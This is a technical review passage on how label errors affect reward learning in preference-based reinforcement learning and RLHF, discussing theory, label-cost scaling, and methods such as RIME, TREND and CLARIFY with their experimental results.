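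The main test used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of chatbot responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, and models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were fitted to those labels. Under plain training, the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes. With smoothing, it kept falling until it levelled off. Language models were then trained against the best reward model from each method. The true reward eventually fell for the plain version but kept rising for the smoothed one. Both methods used their best stopping point, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the advantage. A smaller test with 10 and 20 options also favoured smoothing, but it used only one random seed. None of these tests added slips, so they show that the method copes with Bradley-Terry randomness but not how it performs under uniform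 noise.

### A guarantee for the early phase of training

Im and Li (2025) analyse label errors in training that stops after a limited number of steps, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They study methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a language model directly on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is how much more likely the language model has become to give it than before training. DPO applies the same logistic loss used to train a reward model to the difference in implicit reward between the two responses.

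The theory assumes that the network's internal representations of the training examples form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere. People prefer one answer in the first cluster and the opposite answer in the second. A number γ measures how tight each cluster is. Errors flip each label independently with probability ε, and training ends while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, before the model starts memorising.

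If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the dimension of the representation and c is a constant. The error rate does not appear in this bound. It appears in the condition for the bound to hold, which is that ε must lie below one half by a distance on the order of ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N), with N the number of labels. The tolerable error rate thus approaches 50% as the dataset grows, and tighter clusters get there with fewer labels. At exactly 50%, the model is wrong half the time on average, as it has to be.

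Im and Li tested these predictions on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that express various dispositions and flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. For statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the centres of the clusters of representations are 5.1 apart, compared with 18.3 for statements about acausal trade (bargaining with agents one cannot communicate with). Accuracy on the acausal trade statements stayed high up to a larger error rate, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost linearly. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions had wider separation on both sets and tolerated more errors, while a smaller model had narrower separation and tolerated fewer.

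This makes it risky to quote a single error rate that preference learning can withstand, because a 30% rate that is harmless when the distinction is obvious may do serious damage when it is subtle. The theory also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas in the robot experiments the agent's behaviour determines which segments the annotators see next. Im and Li leave that case to future work.

### What errors cost in labels

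When the clusters are loose or close together, Im and Li find that the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic terms. The factor involving ε arises because each wrong label cancels a correct one, so N labels contain a surplus of about (1 − 2ε)N correct ones. Random fluctuations in this surplus are on the order of √N. To keep the ratio of surplus to fluctuations constant as ε rises, N has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

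| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The rule assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, that the model averages over labels instead of memorising them, and that many labels would need to be averaged even if none were wrong. Where one correct label would be enough, errors increase the number of labels needed by more than the table shows. For example, at a 30% error rate, a majority vote needs 15 labels for the same pair to be right 95% of the time.

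Cheng and colleagues measured how much wrong labels hurt the performance of trained agents. They compared PEBBLE with their own method, RIME, which discards or reverses labels it classifies as unreliable. They ran both methods with uniform label noise, first on a fixed number of labels and then on twice as many. The scores are returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for Button Press, a robot-arm task, averaged over five runs.

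| Task and basic budget | Method | 10% errors | 20% errors | 20%, doubled budget | 30% errors | 30%, doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | RIME | 909 | 806 | 894 | 493 | 741 |
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 656 | 230 | 431 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | RIME | 484 | 400 | 477 | 117 | 301 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 212 | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
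| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

According to the rule, going from 10% to 20% errors should require 1.8 times as many labels, and going from 20% to 30% should require 2.3 times as many. Doubling the number of labels should therefore just about make up for the first increase but not quite for the second. RIME's returns on Walker fit this well, at 894 against 909 for the first increase and 741 against 806 for the second. Its returns on Quadruped fit for the first increase but fall short for the second. Most of these returns have standard deviations of 80 to 184, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

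PEBBLE's results on Button Press do not fit the rule at all. Its success rate drops from 93% to 22% when the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 20%, and 10,000 extra labels raise it only to 26%. This is possibly because plain training memorises the wrong labels among the extra ones along with the correct ones, so the errors do not average out as the rule requires. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

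The rule also fails for RIME once errors become very common. It implies that 4,000 labels at a 40% error rate should work as well as 1,000 at 30%, which gave a return of 741 on Walker. But at 40%, RIME reached only 498 with 1,000 labels, 501 with 5,000 and 555 with 10,000. At a 50% error rate, where the labels are random, RIME still got a return of 217 with 10,000 labels. Its return of 313 with 10,000 labels at 45% is therefore not much better than learning nothing from the annotator.

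For the main RIME results, Cheng and colleagues gave every method they compared twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above as at lower ones, and on Hammer, another robot-arm task, four times as many at 30%. The comparisons between methods are still fair, but the scores understate how much the errors would reduce performance if the number of labels were fixed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth to label up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. They fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 labels. For each new prompt, they sampled many responses, picked the one with the highest predicted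 reward, and recorded how much its true reward exceeded the average.

The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of labels, both with and without noise. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the error-free runs and about 95% to 96% in the noisy ones. For the smallest model with noisy labels, ln M fitted marginally better, so the exact form is uncertain under noise. Aouad and colleagues hypothesize that noise delays when the pattern becomes clear because averaging out the noise takes more labels.

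The 33.6% error rate in Aouad and colleagues' study is not comparable to the same rate in the RIME experiments. Bradley-Terry errors fall mainly on pairs that are nearly equal, where choosing the wrong response matters little, and a reward gap of about 0.7 is enough to produce errors at that rate. The loss function also matches the way the labels arose, so there is no ceiling on the margins and no conflict between them. Each reward model saw every label only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. Aouad and colleagues did not test uniform slips.

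## How label errors spread through training

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a wrong label makes the reward model less accurate, which changes how the agent behaves and therefore which clips the annotator sees next. The error would affect only the trained model if the label were part of an ordinary dataset.

In an example run on Walker, the program collects 500 labels in ten sessions of 50, with 20,000 steps between sessions. In the third session, the annotator compares a clip of upright walking with one of the agent shuffling on its knees, and presses the wrong key.

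1. The program refits the reward model to all 150 labels so far. Suppose the old model put the upright clip ahead by 2, while the new one memorises the label and puts the kneeling clip ahead by 2. Over 50 steps, upright walking has gone from earning 0.04 more per step to earning 0.04 less.
2. The new model recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer. Every stored step that resembles either clip changes, even if the agent took it long before the annotator's slip.
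3. The Q-function learns from the new rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, a lasting difference per step counts 100 times over in the return (1/(1 − 0.99)), so upright walking goes from being worth 4 more than shuffling to being worth 4 less.
4. The policy shifts towards the higher estimates, and the agent spends much of the next 20,000 steps on its knees.
5. The program draws the next pairs from the buffer, which now holds more shuffling. The wrong label stays in the collection for the seven remaining refits.

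The outcome then depends on which behaviors those pairs compare. If some pairs compare shuffling with upright walking, correct labels can outweigh the mistake, and because the program relabels the whole buffer, the correction spreads as widely as the error did. But if nearly all the pairs compare one way of shuffling with another, the annotator can label every pair correctly without correcting the mistake, because those pairs don't include walking.

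Cheng and colleagues prove a general limit on the error in step 3. If the reward model's average error is δ per step over the states and actions that a policy visits, then the average error in that policy's Q-function is at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ at the usual discount factor. But the limit is a poor measure of harm. A model that overestimates the reward at every step by the same amount reaches the limit without changing which policy is best (provided all episodes have the same length), whereas an error of 0.08 in the gap between two gaits was enough to reverse their order in our example. The limit also covers only the states that the current policy visits, and the next update changes the policy.

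### Overrated behaviour and a changing reward

An agent that maximises predicted reward tends to find the behaviours that the reward model overrates, so a model can be right on average and still be badly wrong about what the agent ends up doing. Suppose the agent can choose among ten equally good behaviours, and the error in each predicted return is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The behaviour with the highest prediction is then overrated by about 15 on average. With 100 behaviours, the figure is about 25, and with 1,000 it is about 32.

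Further labelling helps more with overrated behaviour than with underrated behaviour. When the reward model overrates a behaviour, the agent does it often, so annotators see it and can mark it down. When the reward model underrates a good behaviour, the agent stops doing it. Old clips of it stay in the buffer, but new ones become rare, and so do the labels that could correct the error.

Every refit of the reward model also changes the agent's task. Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent with one another, but the Q-function still reflects the previous reward model, and the policy follows the old rewards until the Q-function catches up. Label errors probably make this worse, because a model that memorises a few new mistakes at each refit will change more than one trained only on correct labels. The first such change comes when pre-training ends, and Cheng and colleagues found that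 it can wipe out much of what the agent has learned.

On-policy algorithms suffer less from changes in the reward. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues describe one such algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), as more robust to these changes than the SAC algorithm PEBBLE uses, though PEBBLE did better in most of their experiments.

### What B-Pref found

Those experiments compare PEBBLE with PrefPPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses PPO. Lee and colleagues trained both on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks (Button Press and Sweep Into), with ten runs for each simulated teacher. They gave both methods the same kind of pre-training and chose pairs by ensemble disagreement. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

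Both methods learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Equal and Skip, but they often did poorly with Mistake (10% errors) and Stoc (Bradley-Terry randomness). Averaging out Stoc's errors takes many labels, and the budgets for Walker and Quadruped were at most 2,000. Choosing pairs by disagreement may have added to the problem, because it favours close pairs, which Stoc mislabels most often.

On Quadruped, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle. B-Pref shows this only in charts, but Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with the same teachers and reported the numbers. PEBBLE's average return on Quadruped was 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. On Hammer, the success rates were 37%, 53% and 55%. With five runs each and standard deviations of up to 194 on Quadruped, the differences could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as B-Pref's.

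Oracle's forced choices probably hurt because the cross-entropy loss treats a label for a tiny lead the same as a label for a lead of 20 and keeps pushing the two predictions apart.

Skip discards pairs in which both segments earn little reward. Lee and colleagues describe these as pairs with similar behaviours, which is correct on Walker and Quadruped. Rewards there are never negative, so two sums below the threshold must differ by less than the threshold. With the same threshold, Equal would therefore label every pair that Skip discards as a tie. Both teachers keep some forced choices between nearly equal segments out of the reward model's training data, though Skip does so only for poor behaviour.

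This is a reason to offer human annotators a "tie" or "can't tell" button. The button only helps if they use it when they are unsure, as the simulated teachers are programmed to do. Annotators who guess instead will mislabel some close pairs.

### Methods that save labels

Much of the work after PEBBLE tried to learn more from each label. Cheng and colleagues tested three such methods, all built on PEBBLE, using labels with uniform noise.

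SURF enlarges the dataset with pairs labelled by the reward model. In the settings that Cheng and colleagues used, each labelled pair comes with four unlabelled ones, and the model's prediction is used as a label if its probability is at least 0.99 (0.999 on Cheetah and Sweep Into). SURF also crops 60-step segments to 45–55 steps, so that one human label applies to many slightly different pairs. The threshold excludes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. A probability of 0.99 requires a margin of 4.6, which a model that has memorised a wrong label can reach. It will then give similar pairs the same wrong label and train on those labels.

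RUNE pays the agent a bonus for visiting states where the members of the reward ensemble disagree. The bonus's weight starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. When labels are correct, the members mostly disagree about unfamiliar states, which are worth exploring. When labels for similar segments contradict one another, the members may fit them differently, and the agent then earns a bonus for behaviour that is badly labelled rather than unfamiliar. The bonus is at most about 0.05 per step, because predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, but that is about as large as the difference per step between the two gaits in our example.

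MRN optimises at two levels. The inner level trains the Q-function and the policy on the current reward model. Every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task, the outer level adjusts the reward model to improve the Q-function's performance. That performance has to be judged against the labels, because they are the only record of what the annotator wants. A wrong label therefore affects training twice, once when the reward model fits it and again when MRN evaluates the Q-function against it.

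The table gives returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others, averaged over ten runs and five error rates up to 30%, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 ± 193 | 605 ± 127 | 209 ± 107 | 50% ± 30 | 19% ± 30 | 26% ± 32 |
| SURF | 211 ± 195 | 341 ± 178 | 126 ± 40 | 43% ± 28 | 16% ± 23 | 11% ± 23 |
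| RUNE | 584 ± 272 | 424 ± 205 | 153 ± 131 | 27% ± 19 | 15% ± 19 | 12% ± 19 |
| MRN | 537 ± 281 | 539 ± 170 | 140 ± 88 | 43% ± 31 | 15% ± 23 | 6% ± 10 |

Plain PEBBLE beats all three on every task. The standard deviations are large partly because they combine runs at low and high error rates. If they cover all 50 runs, the averages on Walker have standard errors of about 27 to 40, so PEBBLE's lead there is probably real. On Sweep Into, the four methods are too close to tell apart.

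Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of efficiency has made these methods depend too much on label quality. The evidence is strongest for MRN, because they also ran it with an error-free teacher. With correct labels, MRN scored higher than PEBBLE on Walker (914 to 877), Quadruped (683 to 620) and Hammer (67% to 37%), although five runs are too few to be sure of any of these leads. With wrong labels, it scored lower than PEBBLE on all three tasks. They don't give error-free results for SURF or RUNE, and SURF's return of 211 on Walker is so low that the settings may be part of the cause. However, they report that some label-saving methods matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates and failed as errors became more common. None of these experiments tests the particular mechanisms described above.

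### Choosing pairs that people can judge

Having the program choose which pairs people label is another way to reduce the number of labels needed, and it has a similar weakness. If the reward model already gives one segment a 99% chance of winning, a correct label barely changes the model. A label for a pair rated at fifty-fifty could change it a lot, but people may also find that pair hard to judge.

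The model may predict 0.5 for a pair of clips because it has not yet learned how to value what happens in them, even if the answer would be obvious to an annotator, or because the clips really are about equally good. A single model's prediction cannot distinguish these cases. An ensemble can to some extent, since three predictions of 0.5 suggest a tie, while predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 suggest that the models have not learned how to value the clips.

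Even so, selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement favours close pairs, because the usual measure of disagreement is the spread of the predicted probabilities. If the ensemble members' margins vary by up to 1 on either side of 0, their probabilities run from 0.27 to 0.73. If the margins vary by the same amount around 4, the probabilities run only from 0.95 to 0.99. The uncertainty about the size of the gap is the same in both cases, but the program will pick the first pair.

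Uncertain pairs worked best on Quadruped in B-Pref, despite producing more ties. Those ties came from the Equal teacher, which recognises every near-tie and makes no mistakes on the rest. The experiment therefore shows that informative pairs can make up for the loss of some clear answers, but not whether they can make up for extra wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, which did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. To test the timing of labels, they halved or doubled the number of pairs in the first session, using an error-free teacher and keeping the total fixed, and saw no big gain on most tasks.

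Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, measured how many clear pairs each method selects. They worked offline, with a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and used a simulated annotator who gives no answer when the summed rewards of two segments differ by less than half an average segment's total. On four tasks, only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by OPRL, a method based on ensemble disagreement, were clear enough for an answer. For a plain reward model without this selection rule, the range was 36% to 50%. OPRL's agents still did much better, with a return of 646 on Walker against 323, which again suggests that uncertain pairs are informative. (OPRL also has an ensemble of reward models, so its choice of pairs may not explain the whole difference.)

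CLARIFY tries to find pairs that are informative and clear. It trains a network to map each segment to a point, using the annotator's "too similar to compare" answers as well as the preferences. Training moves the two segments of a clear pair apart and those of an unclear pair together. It also takes clear pairs two at a time, moving the two preferred segments together and the two rejected segments together, and separating each preferred segment from the other pair's rejected one. This second rule gives the network many more examples, since n clear pairs can be combined in about n²/2 ways.

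To choose new pairs, the program compares the distances within the clear and unclear pairs it already has. It favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been more common, and from those picks the ones with the most disagreement. In the simulated tests, 47% to 76% of the chosen pairs were clear. The return on Walker rose to 796, though LiRE, a method that ranks several segments at once, reached 789. When Mu and colleagues chose pairs only by how likely they were to be clear, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% on Dial Turn, another robot-arm task, and from 68% to 49% on Sweep Into. They attributed this to a lack of variety.

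They also tested CLARIFY with people, who gave 100 answers per run on Walker.

| Pairs chosen by | Pairs with a clear answer | Labels that match the ground-truth reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 53% | 67% | 266 |
| CLARIFY | 63% | 87% | 421 |

The gain in accuracy matters more than the gain in clear answers. Under the earlier rule, a label with error rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of an error-free one, so OPRL's 53 labels are worth about 6 correct ones and CLARIFY's 63 are worth about 35. This overstates CLARIFY's advantage because labels for easy pairs also carry less information, and the comparison is based on only three runs per method. In a separate check, Mu and colleagues varied the gap in reward between the two clips. When the gap was wider, people gave an answer more often and their answers matched the reward more often. Most robustness experiments use uniform noise, which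 does not reproduce this pattern.

### Asking a different question

A clear pair can still produce a label that looks wrong if the annotator judges by something other than summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to bring people's answers closer to the preference model the algorithm assumes. In their delivery game, a vehicle on a grid loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

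Suppose the vehicle makes three moves in each of two clips. In the first, it heads away from the destination and picks up a coin, for a summed reward of −2. In the second, it heads straight for the destination, for a summed reward of −3. The first clip has the higher sum, but its detour adds six moves to the trip for one coin. Many people would prefer the second clip, and they would be right if the question is which vehicle is driving well. Their answers would fit a different model, based on regret, which measures how much reward the moves in a clip lose compared with the best possible moves. The regret is 5 for the first clip and 0 for the second.

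Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the game's rewards so that they could check each answer against both models. They then tried to get participants to answer as one model or the other predicts, and compared their answers with a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | clear shift (p < 0.01) | clear shift (p < 0.01) |
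| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | clear shift (p < 0.01) | clear shift (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it, then ask about another game | 10 | clear shift (p < 0.01) | no shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | small shift (p < 0.05) | small shift, not significant |

Showing people the numbers only tests whether the approach can work in principle, because nobody would need labels if the reward were already known. Teaching people to calculate them is practical but tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

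Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To steer people towards summed reward, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to steer them towards regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleports, they also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where each path leaves the vehicle. This wording moved answers significantly towards regret, which was not the model the researchers were aiming for.

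With most of the interventions, reward models fitted to the new labels also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's labels. The main exception was teaching people to add up rewards within a single game, which gave worse results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from such labels.

The groups are small, and the significance tests treat every label as independent even though each person gave up to 50, so the p-values are probably too low. The control groups' results may be more useful. In the experiment with two games, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the summed-reward model. A standard reward model would treat some of the untrained people's answers as errors, even though those people knew the rewards and answered the question they were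 asked.

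## Filtering and flipping suspect labels

Small-loss selection trains only on the labels that the model already predicts well, treating them as correct. Networks usually learn general patterns before exceptions, so wrong labels tend to have higher losses than correct ones early in training.

Much of the early work was on image classification. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) train on nearly every image at first, then drop a growing share of those with the highest losses. After ten passes through the data, this share equals the label error rate, which they assume is known. It has to reach that level before the networks memorise the wrong labels.

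Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when a model's losses separate correct labels from wrong ones. With two possible answers and uniform noise at rate ε, an ideal model fitted to unlimited labels gives a correct label a probability of 1 − ε and a wrong one a probability of ε. Correct labels therefore have the smaller loss whenever ε is below 0.5. The same holds for a real model if all its predicted probabilities are within 0.5 − ε of the ideal ones, a margin of 0.4 at a 10% error rate but only 0.1 at 40%.

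If the model starts far enough off, filtering can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose 100 pairs compare upright walking with shuffling on the knees, 80 labels correctly favour walking, and the model gives shuffling a 0.9 probability of winning each pair. Plain training would soon correct the model, because each of the 80 correct labels has a gradient weight of 0.9 and each of the 20 wrong ones only 0.1, for totals of 72 and 2. A filter that rejects improbable labels removes the 80 correct ones and keeps the 20 wrong ones. The next fit makes the model more confident that shuffling is better, so it gives the correct labels even lower probabilities.

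### RIME's two thresholds

RIME adds such a filter to PEBBLE's training loop. When it updates the reward model, it computes the loss of every recorded label under the current model and sorts the labels using two thresholds.

1. If the loss is below the lower threshold, RIME trains on the label as recorded.
2. If the loss is above the upper threshold, 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.91, it reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
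3. If the loss lies between the two, it leaves the label out of the update.

The original labels stay in the collection, so a label that RIME rejects now can come back later. (Cheng and colleagues define the thresholds by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a prediction is from a label. It equals the cross-entropy loss for any label with a clear winner.)

The lower threshold is

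−ln ρ + αρ + β·s

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, α is a constant set to 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The weight β starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1. Suppose ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.5.

| Threshold | Loss | Predicted probability of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Base, −ln ρ + αρ | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Lower threshold at the start (β = 3) | 3.21 | 0.04 |
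| Lower threshold after the decay (β = 1) | 2.21 | 0.11 |
| Upper threshold | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The base threshold alone would reject any label the model gives a probability below 0.18. The extra term makes the filter more lenient, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing and a correct label for an unfamiliar clip can have a high loss. RIME at first rejects only labels with a probability below 0.04, and later those below 0.11. β reaches its minimum after 60 training steps on the locomotion tasks and after 600 on the robot-arm tasks.

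Cheng and colleagues also tried ensemble disagreement in place of s. It did worse on Walker, possibly because disagreement jumped whenever new labels arrived and the filter then accepted too many of them. Gui and colleagues instead handle fluctuating losses by averaging each example's loss over all of training.

### The bound and its hidden condition

The base threshold comes from a short proof, which assumes that no correct label has a loss above ρ.

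1. The model then gives the correct answer for each pair a probability of at least e^(−ρ).
2. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong answer.
3. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)).
4. For small ρ, this is approximately −ln ρ + ρ/2, which is the base threshold with α = 0.5.

At ρ = 0.2, the exact bound is 1.708 and the approximation is 1.709. For large ρ, the exact bound falls towards zero, while the approximation rises without limit. RIME starts with ρ set to infinity, so the approximation accepts every label at the first update, whereas the exact bound would have rejected them all.

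Step 1 requires the model to already predict the correct answer for the mislabelled pair itself with high probability, even though the only label it has seen for that pair may be wrong. If the model has memorised the wrong label, the label's loss is close to zero and it passes the filter. Measuring ρ cannot reveal this problem, because the program can only compute losses against the labels it has, and it takes ρ from the losses of labels it has already accepted.

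The proof also no longer separates wrong labels from correct ones once ρ exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), because the lower bound for wrong labels is then smaller than the upper bound for correct ones. The guarantee therefore requires the model to favour the correct answer on every pair before filtering.

In practice, RIME's filter became much stricter than in our example. With 30% errors, the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. So on Button Press, RIME ended up rejecting nearly every label that the model disagreed with. The formula gives a threshold of 0.71 only if ρ is at least about 0.70, so the theorem cannot explain why the filter worked there.

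The lenient start seems to matter more than the final value. Cheng and colleagues replaced the moving threshold on Walker with fixed ones, again with a 30% error rate. Thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1, on either side of the value at which RIME settled, gave returns of 256 and 468, compared with 741 for the moving threshold. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 98. At 0.5, the filter accepts a label only if the model assigns that label a probability of at least 0.61, so even in the first session it keeps only labels that match the predictions of a model that has not yet learned the task.

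### The drop after pre-training

RIME is also designed to give the reward model a better start. PEBBLE's pre-training rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. When the first labels arrive, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the Q-function and fits a new reward model to a few dozen labels. If many of these labels are wrong, the new Q-function learns from a poor reward and pushes the policy away from its pre-trained behavior. Cheng and colleagues observed a steep drop in performance at this point on Walker and Quadruped with 30% of the labels wrong.

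RIME's remedy, the warm start, trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the exploration reward. This reward has no fixed scale, so RIME subtracts its mean, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to the reward model's output range, −1 to 1. When pre-training ends, the policy, the Q-function and the reward model all fit the same reward, and RIME keeps all three. With the warm start, the drop was smaller and the agents recovered faster.

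Cheng and colleagues expect the warm start to help the filter too, since a trained model contains more information than a randomly initialized one. But that information is about which states are rare, and a rare state can be a good one, such as standing upright after a long time on the floor, or just an unusual way of falling over.

### RIME's results

Cheng and colleagues ran RIME in the same tests in which PEBBLE beat the three label-saving methods. The scores are again averages over five uniform error rates up to 30%.

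| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | 50% ± 30 | 86% ± 23 |
| Sweep Into | 19% ± 30 | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammer | 26% ± 32 | 42% ± 42 |

RIME did better on every task except Cheetah, where it made no difference. However, not all of the gain comes from handling errors. With error-free labels, RIME's return on Walker was 959 and PEBBLE's was 877, a lead of 82, compared with 146 in the table. The filter had no wrong labels to find in that test, so the warm start is the more likely cause of that lead.

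Cheng and colleagues also removed RIME's components in turn, with five runs for each version.

| Warm start | Filter | Flipping | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% | Button Press, 10% | Button Press, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| yes | no | no | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| no | yes | yes | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| yes | no | yes | 886 | 492 | 90% | 35% |
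| yes | yes | no | 842 | 693 | 97% | 51% |
| yes | yes | yes | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, neither the warm start nor filtering and flipping combined achieved much alone, but together they raised the return from 431 to 741. This is consistent with a filter reinforcing its own mistakes when it starts from a poor model. On Button Press, filtering and flipping raised the success rate from 22% to 65% even without the warm start. That task had 20,000 labels, compared with 1,000 for Walker, and Cheng and colleagues argue that a good start matters most when labels are scarce.

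The evidence for flipping is weaker. Cheng and colleagues say that it puts more labels to use and makes the model's predictions more confident. Adding it to the other two components raised the success rate on Button Press from 51% to 80%, but with standard deviations of 30 and 28 points over five runs, that gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. Such a large effect would also be surprising, because RIME reverses a label only when the model already gives the reversed version a probability above 0.999. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the preference logit is less than 0.001, so the new label barely changes the model.

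Adaptive denoising training, a much simpler filter, came fairly close on some tasks. It drops the labels with the highest losses, up to 30% of all labels. When it was added to PEBBLE and tested with 30% of the labels wrong, it reached 74% on Button Press and a return of 572 on Walker. The 30% limit happened to match the true error rate, which would be unknown with real annotators.

These tests used uniform noise. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that RIME can do worse than methods with no filter when errors depend on the clips.

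### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with people, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recruited five students who knew nothing about robotics and told them only that the robot should do backflips. Each agent learned from 100 labels, collected ten at a time. The researchers ran RIME and PEBBLE side by side for each student and shuffled the clips from both, so the student did not know which method a clip came from. Labelling took about five minutes, plus about 15 minutes of waiting while the agents trained.

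Nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This result is better than expected from the simulations. If the errors had been uniform, 100 labels at a 40% error rate would be worth about four correct ones, since (1 − 2 × 0.4)² = 0.04. With simulated uniform errors at that rate, RIME failed on Cheetah even with 10,000 labels. The students' contradictions were therefore probably less harmful than random ones. Some may have involved clips that were about equally good, and others may reflect a different view of what makes a good backflip. The test compares PEBBLE only with the complete version of RIME, so RIME's advantage could come from the warm start, the filter or both.

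### Reward models that select labels for one another

When a model filters its own training data, each wrong label it keeps makes it more likely to keep similar ones. Han and colleagues addressed this by training two networks at once. For every batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. The networks start from different random weights and so make somewhat different mistakes. A wrong label with a low loss under one may still have a high loss under the other.

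They tested this on images of handwritten digits after changing 45% of the labels, always replacing a given digit with the same wrong one. Plain training classified 57% of the test images correctly. Letting a single network select its own examples raised this to 81%, and having two networks exchange examples raised it to 88%. When they instead replaced 20% of the labels at random, the three methods scored 94%, 97% and 97%, so the exchange helped mainly when errors were very common.

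*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extends the exchange to three reward models. PEBBLE already trains three, but all on the same labels. In TREND, each model computes its loss on every label in a batch and selects the 60% with the lowest losses. The first model's selection trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first. The models start from different weights and train on the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

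Keeping a fixed share of labels is simpler than RIME's moving threshold, but it works best when the share matches the proportion of correct labels. TREND keeps 60%, so a perfect filter would keep exactly the correct labels at a 40% error rate, but at 20% TREND has to discard at least a quarter of the correct ones. Performance on Hammer changed little for shares between 50% and 65%, though it could suffer when the share was too high or too low.

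On Hammer with 40% errors, Huang and colleagues found that about 80% of the labels the filter kept for training were correct. Out of every 100 labels, TREND therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. The 12 wrong labels it kept could do more harm than random errors, because they are the ones that best match another reward model's predictions.

TREND also uses one expert demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. Instead of going through PEBBLE's exploration phase, the policy first learns to copy the expert's actions. Demonstrations then make up half of each batch of policy training data, falling to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. Because the policy learns from them directly, it gets some correct guidance however bad the reward model is.

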